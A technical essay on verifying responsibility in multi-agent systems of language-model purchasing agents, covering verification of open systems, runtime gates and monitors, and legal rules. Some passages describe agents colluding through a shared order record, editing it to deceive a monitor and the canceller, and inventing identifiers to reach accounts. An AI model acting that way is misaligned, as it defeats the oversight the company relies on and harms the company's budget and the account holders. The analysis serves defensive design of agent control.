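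A possible channel can also make it uncertain whether a void exists. When all three agents choose at once and C cannot cancel, the system has four voids. If C might be able to read A's and B's decisions before choosing, the engineer can be certain of only the two voids in which A and B both order.

The engineer can settle an undefined verdict by closing the channel. Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separating the agents' stores and logging their use. Separating the stores removes an action from the may list, while logging only records the action after an agent has taken it.

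Some channels have to stay open because the work depends on them. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents competed to sell goods. After the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The purchasing system's order record is a similar channel, and C cannot cancel selectively without it. The company could have the harness fill in the record from the orders themselves instead of accepting entries from A and B. A and B could still signal each other through what they order, but they could no longer use the record to give C a false count.

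## What can be proved when agents join and leave?

The purchasing model lists three agents, but a real company may add purchasing agents in busy weeks, retire old ones and let suppliers connect their own. In such an open system, a fixed list becomes inaccurate as soon as an agent joins or leaves.

Suppose a newcomer, D, can order or hold, as A and B can. If C can cancel all orders at once, it can still keep the system within budget after D joins, or after a hundred agents like D join. If C can cancel only one order per round, it can prevent A and B from overspending, because at most one order is left. It can't prevent overspending after D joins, because A, B and D may all order, which would leave two orders.

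| Agents present | C can cancel | Harmful outcomes | Voids |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | all orders | 4 | 0 |
| A, B, C | one order | 4 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | all orders | 11 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | one order | 12 | 12 |
| A, B | (C has left) | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, D | (C has left) | 4 | 4 |

A check with three agents gives the same result for both versions of C. Testing a few more sizes would not prove that the system is void-free at every size either, because if C could cancel up to 100 orders, voids would appear only with 103 or more agents. C's departure matters less when only A and B remain, since either of them can keep the system within budget by holding.

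The verdict can change just because another agent might join. If C can cancel one order and D might join before the round closes, C has no plan that works whatever happens. The four harmful outcomes among A, B and C are then voids even in runs where D never joins, as they were when A could have paid the supplier directly.

### Describing agents that have not arrived yet

Formal work on open systems usually replaces the list of agents with a template, a description that every agent of one kind follows. *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) defines a template as a set of local states, an initial state, a set of actions, a protocol that gives the actions available in each state, and a transition function. An agent's next state depends on its current state, its own action, the *set* of actions the other agents take, and the action of a shared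 environment. In the paper's example, the agents are trains that may be outside a tunnel, entering it or inside it, and the environment is a traffic light.

The system starts with no agents. At each step, one of three things happens:

- All the agents present act together with the environment.
- One agent joins, in the template's initial state and with an identity number that no earlier agent has had.
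- One agent leaves, whatever state it is in.

Any number of agents can join, but only finitely many do so in any one run. The properties to check, such as "whenever a train is in the tunnel, it knows that no other train is", cover all agents and all runs. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every reachable state where the agent is present and has the same local state as it does now.

Kouvaros and colleagues prove that no algorithm can settle every question of this kind. Their proof uses lossy counter machines, simple programs whose counters can drop at any time. An open system can simulate such a machine. The environment runs the program, and the number of agents in a particular state is the value of a counter. The program adds one to the counter by recruiting an agent that has joined, and the counter drops when an agent leaves. Mayr proved in 2003 that no algorithm can decide whether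 such a machine always halts from every starting point, so no algorithm can settle every question about open systems.

The problem becomes decidable for what the paper calls collective systems. In these, what happens to an agent cannot depend on whether another agent takes the same action. The procedure checks such a system by adding two states to the template, "waiting" and "gone". If five agents ever take part in an open system, it then becomes a closed system of exactly five, some of them waiting or gone. A property holds in the open system if and only if it holds in the closed one at every size, which an existing method can decide.

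The purchasing game is not collective, because whether A's order overspends depends on whether B orders too. It fits better into the paper's second class, interleaved systems, where actions that affect the budget can happen one at a time. The environment can then move from "no orders" to "one order" to "overspent". The problem is still undecidable in general for this class, so Kouvaros and colleagues offer a procedure that sometimes returns no answer.

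### When one size settles all larger sizes

That procedure relies on cutoffs. A cutoff is a number of agents at which a property holds if and only if it holds for every larger number. An engineer who knows the cutoff can determine whether the property holds for any number of agents by checking only the cutoff and the numbers below it.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, prove that for some systems the cutoff is the number of agents that the property mentions. The property "A robot that has halted knows that every other robot is in the goal region" mentions two, so checking two robots is enough. Their tool checked two robots in under 0.1 seconds, while an ordinary check of 90 robots hit the one-hour limit.

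The theorem needs four conditions:

- All agents are copies of one template.
- At each step, either one agent acts alone or all agents take the same action together, and an agent's next state depends only on its own action.
- The property concerns every run, not the existence of some run.
- The property does not use "in the next step", which would make it possible to count the agents.

The proof turns a run of a large system into a run of a small one by deleting the extra agents, which works because they never changed the states of the others. It also turns a run of a small system into a run of a large one by adding agents that copy the first agent's moves, so that they never block a joint action.

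The purchasing system violates the second condition because one agent's order changes what another agent's order does. "Two agents have overspent" mentions only two agents, but when C can cancel 100 orders, the first voids appear at 103 agents. The theorem also does not cover claims about what an agent can do.

For open interleaved systems, the 2019 procedure first tries existing methods on the version with waiting and departed agents. If they are inconclusive, it looks for a cutoff that holds when the number of agents is fixed. It then checks that a newcomer can do nothing until the next step that all agents take together, and that this step puts the newcomer in the same state as the agents already there. If both conditions hold, newcomers add no new behaviour and the same cutoff works for the open system. A company could try to meet these conditions by admitting new purchasing agents only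 at the start of a round.

Kouvaros and colleagues tested their tool, MCMAS-OP, on two small examples. For the first, which had robots on a track with four positions, building the model took 30 seconds and produced 1.49 million states, and all three properties held. The second, the train example, needed 45 states and about two milliseconds. The tool proved that two trains are never in the tunnel together, but it refuted the claim that a red light always turns green again. A train can leave the system while it is in the tunnel, and the light then stays red forever. A purchasing agent could cause the same problem if the company shut it down while it had the order record locked.

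### Limiting how many agents are present at once

*Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio, 2015) instead allows infinitely many agents to pass through the system over time but limits how many agents and data items any one state can contain. There are finitely many types of agent, and behaviour may depend on how agents and data are related but not on their particular names.

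Under these conditions, a finite model exists that satisfies exactly the same properties of time and knowledge, because it can reuse the names of agents that have left. If *b* is the limit, the model needs 2*b* names to keep those in one state apart from those in the next. It also needs one name for each individual that the property mentions by name, plus either the number of variables in the property or *b* times the most parameters that any action has, whichever is larger. With *b* = 10, no named individuals, two variables and one parameter per action, 30 names are enough, even if thousands of agents come and go.

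The theorem guarantees that a finite model exists, but the paper leaves methods for building one to future work. It also doesn't cover strategic ability.

If the harness enforces a limit of ten agents, an engineer can take a more direct approach, which the paper does not discuss, and model the system as ten slots, each either empty or occupied by an agent of a known type. Joining and leaving are then ordinary steps in a finite game, and the void check can run on it. The model has to record when one agent replaces another in a slot, because the new agent is not responsible for what the previous one could have prevented.

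### Counting agents instead of naming them

De Masellis and Goranko (2019), in *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems*, do handle strategic ability. They assume that all agents have the same actions in each state, and that the next state depends only on how many agents take each action. They divide the agents into controllable ones, which follow a common plan, and uncontrollable ones, which may do anything. The formula ⟨⟨C, N⟩⟩ G φ means that C controllable agents have a joint strategy that keeps φ true forever against N uncontrollable ones. (C here is a number, not the purchasing agent.)

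The purchasing system fits this logic if each agent can place one order, cancel one order or do nothing. The system overspends if orders exceed cancellations by at least two. The controllable agents do best by all cancelling, and the worst case is that all the others order. With C controllable agents and N others, the controllable agents can therefore keep the system within budget exactly when N ≤ C + 1.

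The logic can also express "for every number" and "there is a number", and the order matters:

- For every number of opponents, there is a number of controllable agents that can prevent overspending. This is true, because adding cancellers always helps.
- There is a number of controllable agents that can prevent overspending against every number of opponents. This is false when each agent can cancel only one order, but true when one cancellation removes all orders.

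The first statement can be true of a system with many voids. Two cancellers can together prevent overspending against three opponents, but neither can do so alone, because the other might order instead of cancelling. Void-freedom concerns a single agent, so with *n* agents the relevant formula has C = 1 and N = *n* − 1. This version of the purchasing system is void-free with up to three agents and has voids with four or more.

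In other systems, adding controllable agents does not help even the group. De Masellis and Goranko give an example in which seven controllable agents can force an outcome against five opponents, but no number of controllable agents can force it against eleven.

The logic is useful for open systems because ability against N opponents carries over to any smaller number, since missing opponents are equivalent to opponents that do nothing. A verdict for N = 10 therefore also covers a system where the number of opponents varies but never exceeds ten. This assumes that an idle agent has no effect, which may be wrong for language-model agents if each new agent adds text to a shared record that the others must read.

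The second result applies to models with finitely many states. If C agents can succeed against each number of opponents, they have a single strategy that works against any number, so they do not need to know how many opponents are present. A fixed group has only finitely many strategies in such a model, because each strategy depends only on the current state. If each strategy failed against some number of opponents, all of them would fail against the largest of those numbers.

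To check a formula, the algorithm starts with all the harmless states and repeatedly removes those from which the controllable agents cannot force the system to stay among the remaining ones. To find which states to remove, it checks statements about adding and comparing whole numbers. For the purchasing system, the statement is that the controllable agents can divide themselves among ordering, cancelling and doing nothing so that orders stay below cancellations plus two, however the other agents divide themselves. An algorithm can determine whether any statement in this kind of arithmetic is true.

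In a later summary with the same title, De Masellis and Goranko (2021) place the worst case for the full logic in a complexity class far above NP. The problem is NP-complete when the number of controllable agents is fixed, and takes only polynomial time if the number of actions is also fixed. Void checks always concern one controllable agent, so they fall into the easier case where that number is fixed.

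The main restriction is that all agents must have the same actions, so an engineer cannot directly describe a system in which agent C can cancel but agents A and B cannot.

### Testing a plan against any number of agents

Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020), in *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, allow several agent templates, each with any number of agents. Their method determines whether the system can reach a bad state at any size. It starts from the bad states, finds the states that could lead to them in one step, and repeats. The system is unsafe if this search reaches a possible starting state, and safe if it stops finding new states first.

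Felli and colleagues point out that this differs from checking whether an agent has a strategy to prevent the bad state, but their example suggests a way to use it for that purpose. In the example, a cannon defends a target from robots that attack through waypoint A or B. The cannon can block one waypoint with a pulse and fire at the other. Once the engineer commits the cannon to blocking A and firing whenever robots reach B, the system is safe against any number of robots, provided that each blast destroys every robot at B. If each blast is only guaranteed to hit one robot, then when two arrive together, one can get through.

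The same approach works for C, although this application is an inference. The engineer makes C part of the environment, fixes its plan as "always cancel", and lets every other agent take any action on its may list. If no number of agents can then overspend, C has a strategy that prevents overspending however many agents there are, and the system is void-free as long as C is present. The plan can use only must actions and information that C certainly has. If the check fails, C may still have a different plan that prevents overspending.

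The reliability of the result depends on how agents act together. If any subset of the agents may act at a step, both "safe" and "unsafe" results are correct, but the search may never end. It does end if the rules and the bad states never compare one agent's data directly with another's. "Two different agents have ordered" meets this condition. If every agent that can act must do so, a "safe" result is still correct, but an "unsafe" one may come from a run that cannot happen, which is less dangerous for a void-free verdict than a false "safe" result.

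The tool took 2.7 seconds to find an attack on a cannon with no fixed plan, and 6.7 seconds to prove a train system with two types of train safe. With three more copies of one train type, the proof took 58 seconds. The number of agents is unlimited in all these cases, and the running time grows with the number of templates.

| Work | How the number of agents varies | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
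| Kouvaros and Lomuscio | unknown, but fixed during a run | time and knowledge |
| Belardinelli and colleagues | changes during a run, with a limit at any moment | time and knowledge |
| Kouvaros and colleagues | changes during a run, with no limit | time and knowledge |
| De Masellis and Goranko | can change at every step | strategic ability, if all agents have the same actions |
| Felli and colleagues | unknown | whether a bad state is reachable |

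Felli and colleagues also describe a 2019 framework by Condurache, De Masellis and Goranko that lets agents join and leave and can verify strategic ability by reducing the question to automatically constructing a strategy.

### What could a template for a learned agent be?

These frameworks date from 2013 to 2021, and none deals with language models. They all assume that newcomers follow a few known descriptions, but no such description exists for the behaviour of a language-model agent. Two agents with the same weights can act differently because their prompts differ, and a supplier's agent may run on a model that the company has never seen.

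An engineer can still write a template for the interface through which every newcomer has to act. Its states might be "registered", "order pending" and "suspended", and its protocol would allow every request that the interface accepts in each state. Like the earlier harness model, the template then works as a may list, whatever network is behind the interface. It also covers any coordination among newcomers, as long as they have no other way to affect the system or one another. Monitoring after deployment would have to check that this condition holds.

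The interface does not provide a must list, so the engineer should treat each new agent as a possible source of harm as soon as it joins, but assume it can prevent harm only after it has passed the tests for must actions. The counting logic would need an extension to do this, because it gives the preventing agent and its opponents the same actions.

In an open system, an owner can get around a limit on each agent by registering more agents. If the interface accepts one order per agent, a supplier who registers fifty agents can place fifty orders. With a registry that links each agent to its owner, the company could limit orders per owner instead, as long as owners cannot register under several names.

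The model must also specify who controls arrivals and departures. In the 2019 semantics, agents simply join and leave. That is enough to prove properties of all runs, but claims about ability need more detail. If A can launch a copy of itself, that launch belongs on A's may list, and C's guarantee must still hold when A uses it. C's guarantee fails if A can get C removed.

### When is an updated model a new agent?

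Suppose the company replaces the language model inside C but keeps the harness, permissions and name. None of the frameworks covers this case, but the distinction between the two lists suggests an answer.

If an update changes C's model but not its harness, C's may list stays the same, because it comes from the harness. The engineer can therefore treat C as the same agent when analyzing what it might do wrong. But C's must list comes from tests of the old model, which don't show what the new one can reliably do. When analyzing what C can prevent, the engineer should treat the update as one agent leaving and another joining. In the earlier example with 20 states, the company would have to repeat about 12,000 tests before it could conclude that the new C can reliably cancel.

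A smaller change, such as a new prompt, a shorter context window or a different sampling method, can also invalidate the evidence for a must action. A change to the tools can affect both lists. If an outside provider can change the model without notice, the company can't know whether its tests still apply, so cancelling belongs only on the may list.

In the 2019 semantics, a newcomer starts in the template's initial state, but an updated C may inherit an unfinished conversation and a stored count of open orders. If the company updates C in the middle of a round, the engineer has to model a newcomer that can start in any state where the old C could have stopped. The company can avoid this by updating C between rounds and starting it with an empty memory.

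### Who is responsible after C has left?

Suppose A, B and C stay within budget in the first round. C then leaves and D joins, and in the second round A and B order while D holds. No single agent could have prevented the outcome in the second round. Whether it is a void depends on what C could have done earlier.

If C was free to stay, it had a preventing strategy in the first round, which was to stay and cancel in every round. C is then backward responsible for harm that occurred after it left, and there is no void. If the company could retire C between rounds, C never had a strategy that covered the second round, so the outcome is a void among the agents.

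The first verdict may seem harsh, because an agent that could have stayed forever would remain responsible for every later overspend, however long ago it left. People do not usually judge a former employee this way, especially one who gave notice. An engineer can limit the effect by starting a separate history for each budget period, so that only the agents present during that period can be responsible, but more outcomes then count as voids. The second verdict leaves out the company, which chose to retire C without a replacement. As with prompts and settings, the engineer should record, alongside the check, who controls this decision.

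The harness can prevent this situation by holding all orders until an agent that has passed the cancellation tests has had its turn. If C leaves, nothing would go to the supplier until a tested replacement arrives. If each canceller can remove only one order, the harness must also admit at most two other agents that can order, because adding a second canceller would not give any single agent the power to prevent overspending.

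## Does a design-time guarantee survive deployment?

A void-free verdict means that no void can occur if the model is right about which agents there are, their actions, the effects of those actions and what the agents know. The check proves this conditional before the system runs, but it can't prove that the model is right, because much of that depends on what happens later. As Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, nobody can settle the assumptions about a component's environment until they know what that environment will be.

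Suppose that in the purchasing system C acts last, cancels if both A and B ordered, and otherwise holds. The promise then depends on these assumptions:

| Type | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A and B can only order or hold, and C can cancel whenever two orders are open | A finds a payment login |
| Effects | No order reaches the supplier before C's turn, and cancelling removes every open order | The supplier starts to ship at once |
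| Knowledge | C sees the orders that A and B really placed | A changes B's entry in the order record |
| Membership | Nobody else can spend from the budget, and C stays until the round closes | D joins, and C's plan ignores D's orders |

If one of these fails, the system may still be void-free for some other reason, but the check no longer shows it.

### Proving C's part separately

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to organise such a proof. The engineer proves something about one component under an assumption about everything else, then proves separately that everything else meets the assumption. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2022), in *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, extend the method to claims about strategies. For a single agent, their rule amounts to this:

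1. C has a strategy for its goal in an environment that may do anything the assumption allows.
2. The rest of the real system does only what the assumption allows.
3. Therefore, C has a strategy for its goal in the real system.

The rule is sound because a strategy that works against a set of possible behaviours also works against any subset of them, which is also why may lists are safe for A and B. In the group version, each member has its own goal, and it follows that the group can achieve all the goals together. A void check needs only the single-agent version.

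Splitting the proof also reduces computation. Mikulski and colleagues tested it on an election in which a coercer may punish voters. They checked whether one voter can ensure that they are never punished unless they voted for the first candidate. For the split version, they replaced the rest of the system with a simplified coercer who waits only for that voter's report. With five voters, the full model had 6.4 million states and the check had not finished after two hours. The split version had about 55,000 states and took at most 8 seconds. With seven voters, neither version finished. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) develops two schemes of this kind for agents with imperfect information.

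The engineer can compute the assumption instead of guessing it. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) computes the weakest one, the least restrictive condition on a neural network's outputs under which the rest of the system stays safe. An engineer could adapt this by fixing C's plan and computing what A and B must never do. The result would forbid direct payment but allow private messages between A and B, because C's plan works despite them. The engineer would then have fewer assumptions to protect after deployment.

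### Blocking everything that is not on the list

The most direct protection is a gate between the agents and their tools that blocks any action not on the may list. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) distinguishes such enforcement from monitors that only flag a violation and from monitors that repair the damage afterwards.

Of these, only enforcement changes what A can do. C's guarantee fails as soon as A is able to pay the supplier directly, even if it never does, so the company has to make that payment impossible. A gate that allows only listed actions also blocks actions nobody thought of, provided that A can't get around the gate and that the listed actions have no effects beyond those in the model.

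A gate can also refuse valid actions by mistake. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) studies programs that inspect an agent's command before it runs, for example by checking that the installed version of a tool supports the command's options. The paper accepts occasional mistaken refusals as recoverable. That is reasonable for A's orders, since A can try again. But if the gate wrongly refuses C's cancel command just before the round closes, C loses the power on which the verdict depends. The engineer therefore has to test C's must actions with the gate in place.

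There is little evidence on how well such controls work. Dantas and colleagues highlight two results in their survey. In one study of household agents, a run-time monitor reduced unsafe actions by 65.37%. In another, a verifier blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

The survey rates the certainty of the evidence from both studies as "Very Low", the lowest grade on the medical GRADE scale. This grade, which seven of the survey's nine main claims receive, means that the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. The survey lowered the safe-completion finding by three grades because it comes from one study of one kind of simulated task and its headline figures have no confidence intervals.

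The original papers are a further reason for caution. The 65.37% comes from Wang and colleagues, whose monitor did not block anything in that configuration. When it predicted a less than 90% chance of staying safe, it added a warning to the agent's prompt. Another configuration halted the agent instead:

| Response to predicted danger | Unsafe rate | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
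| Warn the agent | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The survey gives the completion rate with warnings as 80.4%, but that figure is a percentage of the completion rate without monitoring. The larger problem for a responsibility model is that a warning does not remove any actions from A's may list.

The other result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which ran 2,970 simulated airline and retail tasks with two small open-weight models. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with a different prompt. The 94% figure applies to one model on retail tasks, and the paper describes it as a share of actions in one place and a share of episodes in another.

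The study's results don't support the survey's graded claim that "Enforcement reduces SSR", meaning that blocking unsafe actions lowers the rate of safe and correct task completion. Without a verifier, the agents completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks safely, depending on the model and domain. With the verifier that knew the company's policy, they completed between 0% and 4.7%, and the rate did not fall for either model in either domain. The clearest drawback was that the versions with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

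Unsafe completions happened mainly because agents made up identifiers. When one customer declined to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" with an invented postcode, and the simulated system gave it access to an account. Sah and colleagues propose a gate in ordinary code that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier tool result. The purchasing system would need something similar, because a gate that checks only the type of action would let A place an order in B's name.

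Enforcement can also improve performance. The survey describes Agent-C, which steers a language model towards a permitted tool call as the model writes it, instead of rejecting the finished call. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The survey gives the evidence for full compliance its lowest grade too.

### What a monitor can and cannot see

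A gate can stop A from paying, but it can't stop the supplier from changing its cancellation policy or make C notice an order. For assumptions like these, the company can run a monitor that compares events with the model and withdraws the verdict when they don't match.

Robotics researchers have used this approach for years. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) verifies a system under assumptions about its surroundings, then monitors whether those assumptions still hold. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, describes monitors that signal when an earlier verification is no longer valid. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a vehicle that enters a safe stop mode when its environment no longer matches the model. The equivalent for the purchasing system would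 be to freeze all orders.

Responsibility is harder to monitor than the distance to the next car, because it depends on what agents could have done as well as what they did. The table applies this to the purchasing assumptions.

| Type | A monitor can see | A monitor cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A pays directly, or C ignores an instruction to cancel | A could pay directly but has not done so |
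| Effects | The supplier ships a cancelled order | The supplier would ship the next one |
| Knowledge | The text that C received | Whether C can act on that text |
| Membership | A new agent registers | Two registered agents share an owner who used different names |

An unused ability can invalidate past verdicts. Suppose A got a payment login in January and first used it in June. In March, A and B both ordered, C held, and the company concluded that C was responsible. The monitor withdrew that verdict in June, but it was already wrong in March, because A could have paid directly then. The company therefore has to withdraw the verdicts it has reached since A got the login. If nobody knows when that was, it has to go back to the last time someone reliably confirmed that A had no login.

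The monitor's own view can be wrong too. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, note that run-time verification traditionally assumes that the monitor perceives everything accurately, an assumption that often fails in real environments. If the purchasing monitor reads the order record and A can edit that record, A can mislead the monitor and C with the same change. Sokolsky and colleagues identify another source of error in the software libraries that often change the format of input before the monitored component receives it, so they add a second proof that each alarm corresponds to a real violation.

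### When the monitor is unsure

Some events need interpretation. If A emails the supplier, a classifier might estimate a 45% chance that the email places an order, and a 25% chance that a second email does. A monitor that blocks only emails above 50% lets both through. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one email places an order is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. If the emails never both place an order, that chance is 70%.

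*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on such risks without assuming independence. In its example, an agent removes sensitive data from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends the merged file to an outsider. The first file is sensitive with probability 0.9, the second with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1.

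- If the three events are independent, the first file leaks with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The chance of any leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 27.2%.
- In the worst case, the tool fails only on sensitive data, so the first file leaks with probability 0.1. If this never coincides with the second file being sensitive, the chance of a leak is 0.1 + 0.2 = 30%.

A company that blocks transfers at 30% risk would stop this one only if it used the worst-case figure. The gap can be much larger in long chains. If an agent runs the same removal tool twice and it misses the same data both times, the second run adds no protection, but the independence formula still squares the failure rate.

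An exact calculation has to consider every combination of true and false facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve a smaller problem that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that this approximation never understates the worst-case risk, though it can block too much.

The proof assumes that the engineer has measured the tools' failure rates on representative data, that an attacker cannot change those rates, and that nobody can bypass the monitor. The method only limits the probability of a violation, so an email order that could get through 5% of the time stays on A's "may" list.

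### A checked protocol that agents do not quite follow

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what happens to a design-time proof in a running system. A language model writes a protocol for a team of agents, specifying who may send which messages and who may lock which shared resources. A model checker for TLA+ then searches for deadlocks, in which agents wait for one another forever, and returns any it finds for repair. All 48 test protocols passed, 30 at the first attempt and the rest after one to four repairs.

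The team then copied each agent's part of the protocol into its prompt and compared four ways of running the agents. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini, with 432 runs per row. In a livelock, agents keep acting without making progress.

| How the agents coordinated | Met every objective | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, and a monitor that rejects undeclared messages and locks | 81.5% | 8.8% |
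| Protocol in the prompt only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Software handles all messages and locks for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Free chat without a protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The model checker had ruled out deadlock, but only for agents that take their steps in the specified order. The monitor enforced the permitted messages and locks but not the order of steps, which was specified only in the prompts. Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to agents that took steps out of order. Even so, on 15 tasks, protocols that had passed the check led to deadlock or livelock in 14.1% of runs, compared with 31.1% for versions that had not.

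The third row is better evidence than the retail and airline study that strict enforcement can reduce task success. Moving coordination from the agents to the controlling software halved the rate of deadlock and livelock, but it also nearly halved the share of runs that met every objective. The software could not adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly.

### Making the prohibited action a violation

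If the company can't remove A's ability to pay directly, it can forbid A to use it. Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, study rules of this kind, which they call laws. A law is a set of banned actions that agents are still able to take. When harm occurs, an agent can be responsible in either of two ways:

- It is **legally responsible** if it took a banned action.
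- It is **counterfactually responsible** if nobody took a banned action and it had a lawful action that would have prevented the harm, whatever lawful actions the others took.

A law is gap-free if every harmful outcome has at least one responsible agent. In the paper's example, three factories each choose one day in a three-day cycle to dump waste, and the fish die if all three choose the same day. Without a law, no factory can guarantee on its own that the fish survive. Banning factory *a* from dumping on the first day closes the gap. If all three dump that day, *a* is responsible because it broke the law. If all three dump on another day, *b* and *c* are responsible because either could have safely chosen the first day.

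The same approach works for the purchasing system in which A can pay directly. Ten of its 18 joint choices overspend, and all ten are voids. Suppose the company bans direct payment:

| What happened | Outcomes | Responsible without the ban | Responsible with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid the supplier directly | 6 | nobody | A, for breaking the rule |
| At least two agents ordered, A did not pay directly, and C did not cancel | 4 | nobody | C, for failing to cancel |

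The ban restores C's responsibility because C now has to allow only for what A and B may lawfully do, and cancelling prevents the harm in all of those cases. Shi and Naumov prove more generally that a law is gap-free exactly when obeying it rules out the harm or some agent has a lawful action that prevents the harm as long as the others obey.

A single ban can also repair the version without a cancel action, in which four of the eight joint choices are voids. If the company forbids A to order, A is responsible for the three of those four outcomes in which it orders anyway. B and C are both responsible for the fourth, since either could have held. In the paper's formal model, a ban on an action applies to every agent that has it, so the engineer would have to list "A orders" as a separate action. Finding the smallest gap-free law is NP-hard, but a fast algorithm can find one with at most *n*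 times as many bans as necessary, where *n* is the number of agents.

### What changes when responsibility depends on a rule

The ban doesn't protect the budget, because A can still pay directly and C still can't stop A's payments. The same ten outcomes still overspend. "Void-free" meant that somebody had the power to prevent each harm, whereas "gap-free" means only that somebody broke a rule or could have prevented the harm if everyone else had obeyed.

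That standard can be too easy to meet. A law that bans every action is gap-free, because any harmful outcome then involves a violation. An engineer should also check that the agents can do their jobs within the rules. Learned agents may be unable to comply at all, since A's network may take a banned action even when its prompt states the ban. Before relying on the ban, the engineer should test whether A can comply, in the same way as testing whether C can cancel.

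Unnecessary bans can also excuse the wrong agent. Suppose C can cancel, nobody can pay directly, and the company forbids A to order. A and B then both order while C holds. C could have cancelled both orders, so it would be responsible if there were no ban. Under the ban, only A is responsible, because Shi and Naumov look for counterfactual responsibility only when nobody has broken the law. The company could avoid this by also holding C responsible whenever C could have prevented the harm even if other agents broke the rules.

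Rules do have a practical advantage for monitoring, because a monitor can detect when A pays directly but not whether A could have. If the ban was already in force in March, A's unused ability to pay directly doesn't change who was responsible then, so the company would not have to revise its finding about C in March when A first pays directly in June.

Shi and Naumov start from the legal maxim "everything which is not forbidden is allowed", so an action that nobody listed is lawful and can reopen the gap. The engineer can reverse this default, which goes beyond their paper. Each agent gets one extra action called "anything else", with unknown effects, and the law bans it. If harm occurs, there are two possibilities:

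- Some agent did something unlisted, so it is legally responsible.
- Every agent took only listed actions, so the original check applies and finds a responsible agent.

A ban on unlisted actions doesn't require the engineer to know what those actions are or what they do, but they have to show up in the logs. The ban also doesn't cover listed actions with unexpected effects. For example, if the supplier charges twice for an ordinary order, nobody has broken a rule. A blanket ban also forbids useful improvisation, which is often the reason for using a language model. Shi and Naumov's results cover only single-round games, so a longer run would need a way to separate violations that led to the harm from unrelated ones. Otherwise, A's unauthorised search for an exchange rate on Monday could excuse C for failing to cancel on Friday.

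### When to repeat the check

Deployed systems change constantly, and repeating every test after each edit would be expensive. Because assume-guarantee reasoning separates C's abilities from the limits on everyone else, the engineer can often repeat only one part. Dantas and colleagues note the same benefit in work that verifies memory, tool use and human approval separately. For the purchasing system, where the verdict relies on C, the rules for voids imply the following:

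| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| C's prompt | Tests of C's must actions |
| A's or B's prompt | Usually nothing |
| New tool for A or B | Analysis of the tool's effects, then the void check |
| Tool removed from A or B | Nothing |
| New tool for C | Analysis of the tool's effects, the void check and C's tests |
| Supplier's cancellation policy | Analysis of the effects of cancelling, then the void check |
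| New task or new definition of harm | The void check, and C's tests if C will face new situations |

Changing A's prompt usually doesn't matter because A's may list already includes everything the harness permits. But a new prompt could matter if it contained a password that gave A new actions, or if it made A write much longer messages, so that C had to find the orders in longer threads than those in its tests.

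Changes to the task are easy to overlook because no software has to change. If the budget grows to cover two orders, only one of the 12 joint choices in the original game overspends, and any of the three agents could have prevented it. If the company instead lets the agents buy non-refundable annual subscriptions, cancelling may stop the renewal without recovering the money. C's cancel tool would still work as it did in the tests, but it would no longer prevent overspending.

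Assumptions that software enforces are the most likely to survive a change. Xia and colleagues reran their experiments with GPT-5 nano, a weaker model. The monitor rejected 2,350 invalid coordination attempts, up from 1,354, but the enforced rules held, and no agent broke a lock with either model. Average task completion, which depends on the model's own competence, fell by about 15 percentage points in the two set-ups with enforcement and by 30 to 36 points in the other two.

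Repeating the model check may take little time. Each of Xia and colleagues' protocols took less than a minute to check, so a company could run such a check automatically before every update. Most of the effort would go into testing C again.

So that nobody skips this, the harness can store a fingerprint of the prompts, tool definitions, permissions and model version that passed the check, and hold all orders when any of them changes. The fingerprint won't change if the supplier adopts a new policy or the provider alters the model without changing its version name. To catch those changes, the company needs scheduled tests, including small real orders that C has to cancel. If C fails a test, cancelling moves back to its "may" list, and a person should approve orders until C passes again.
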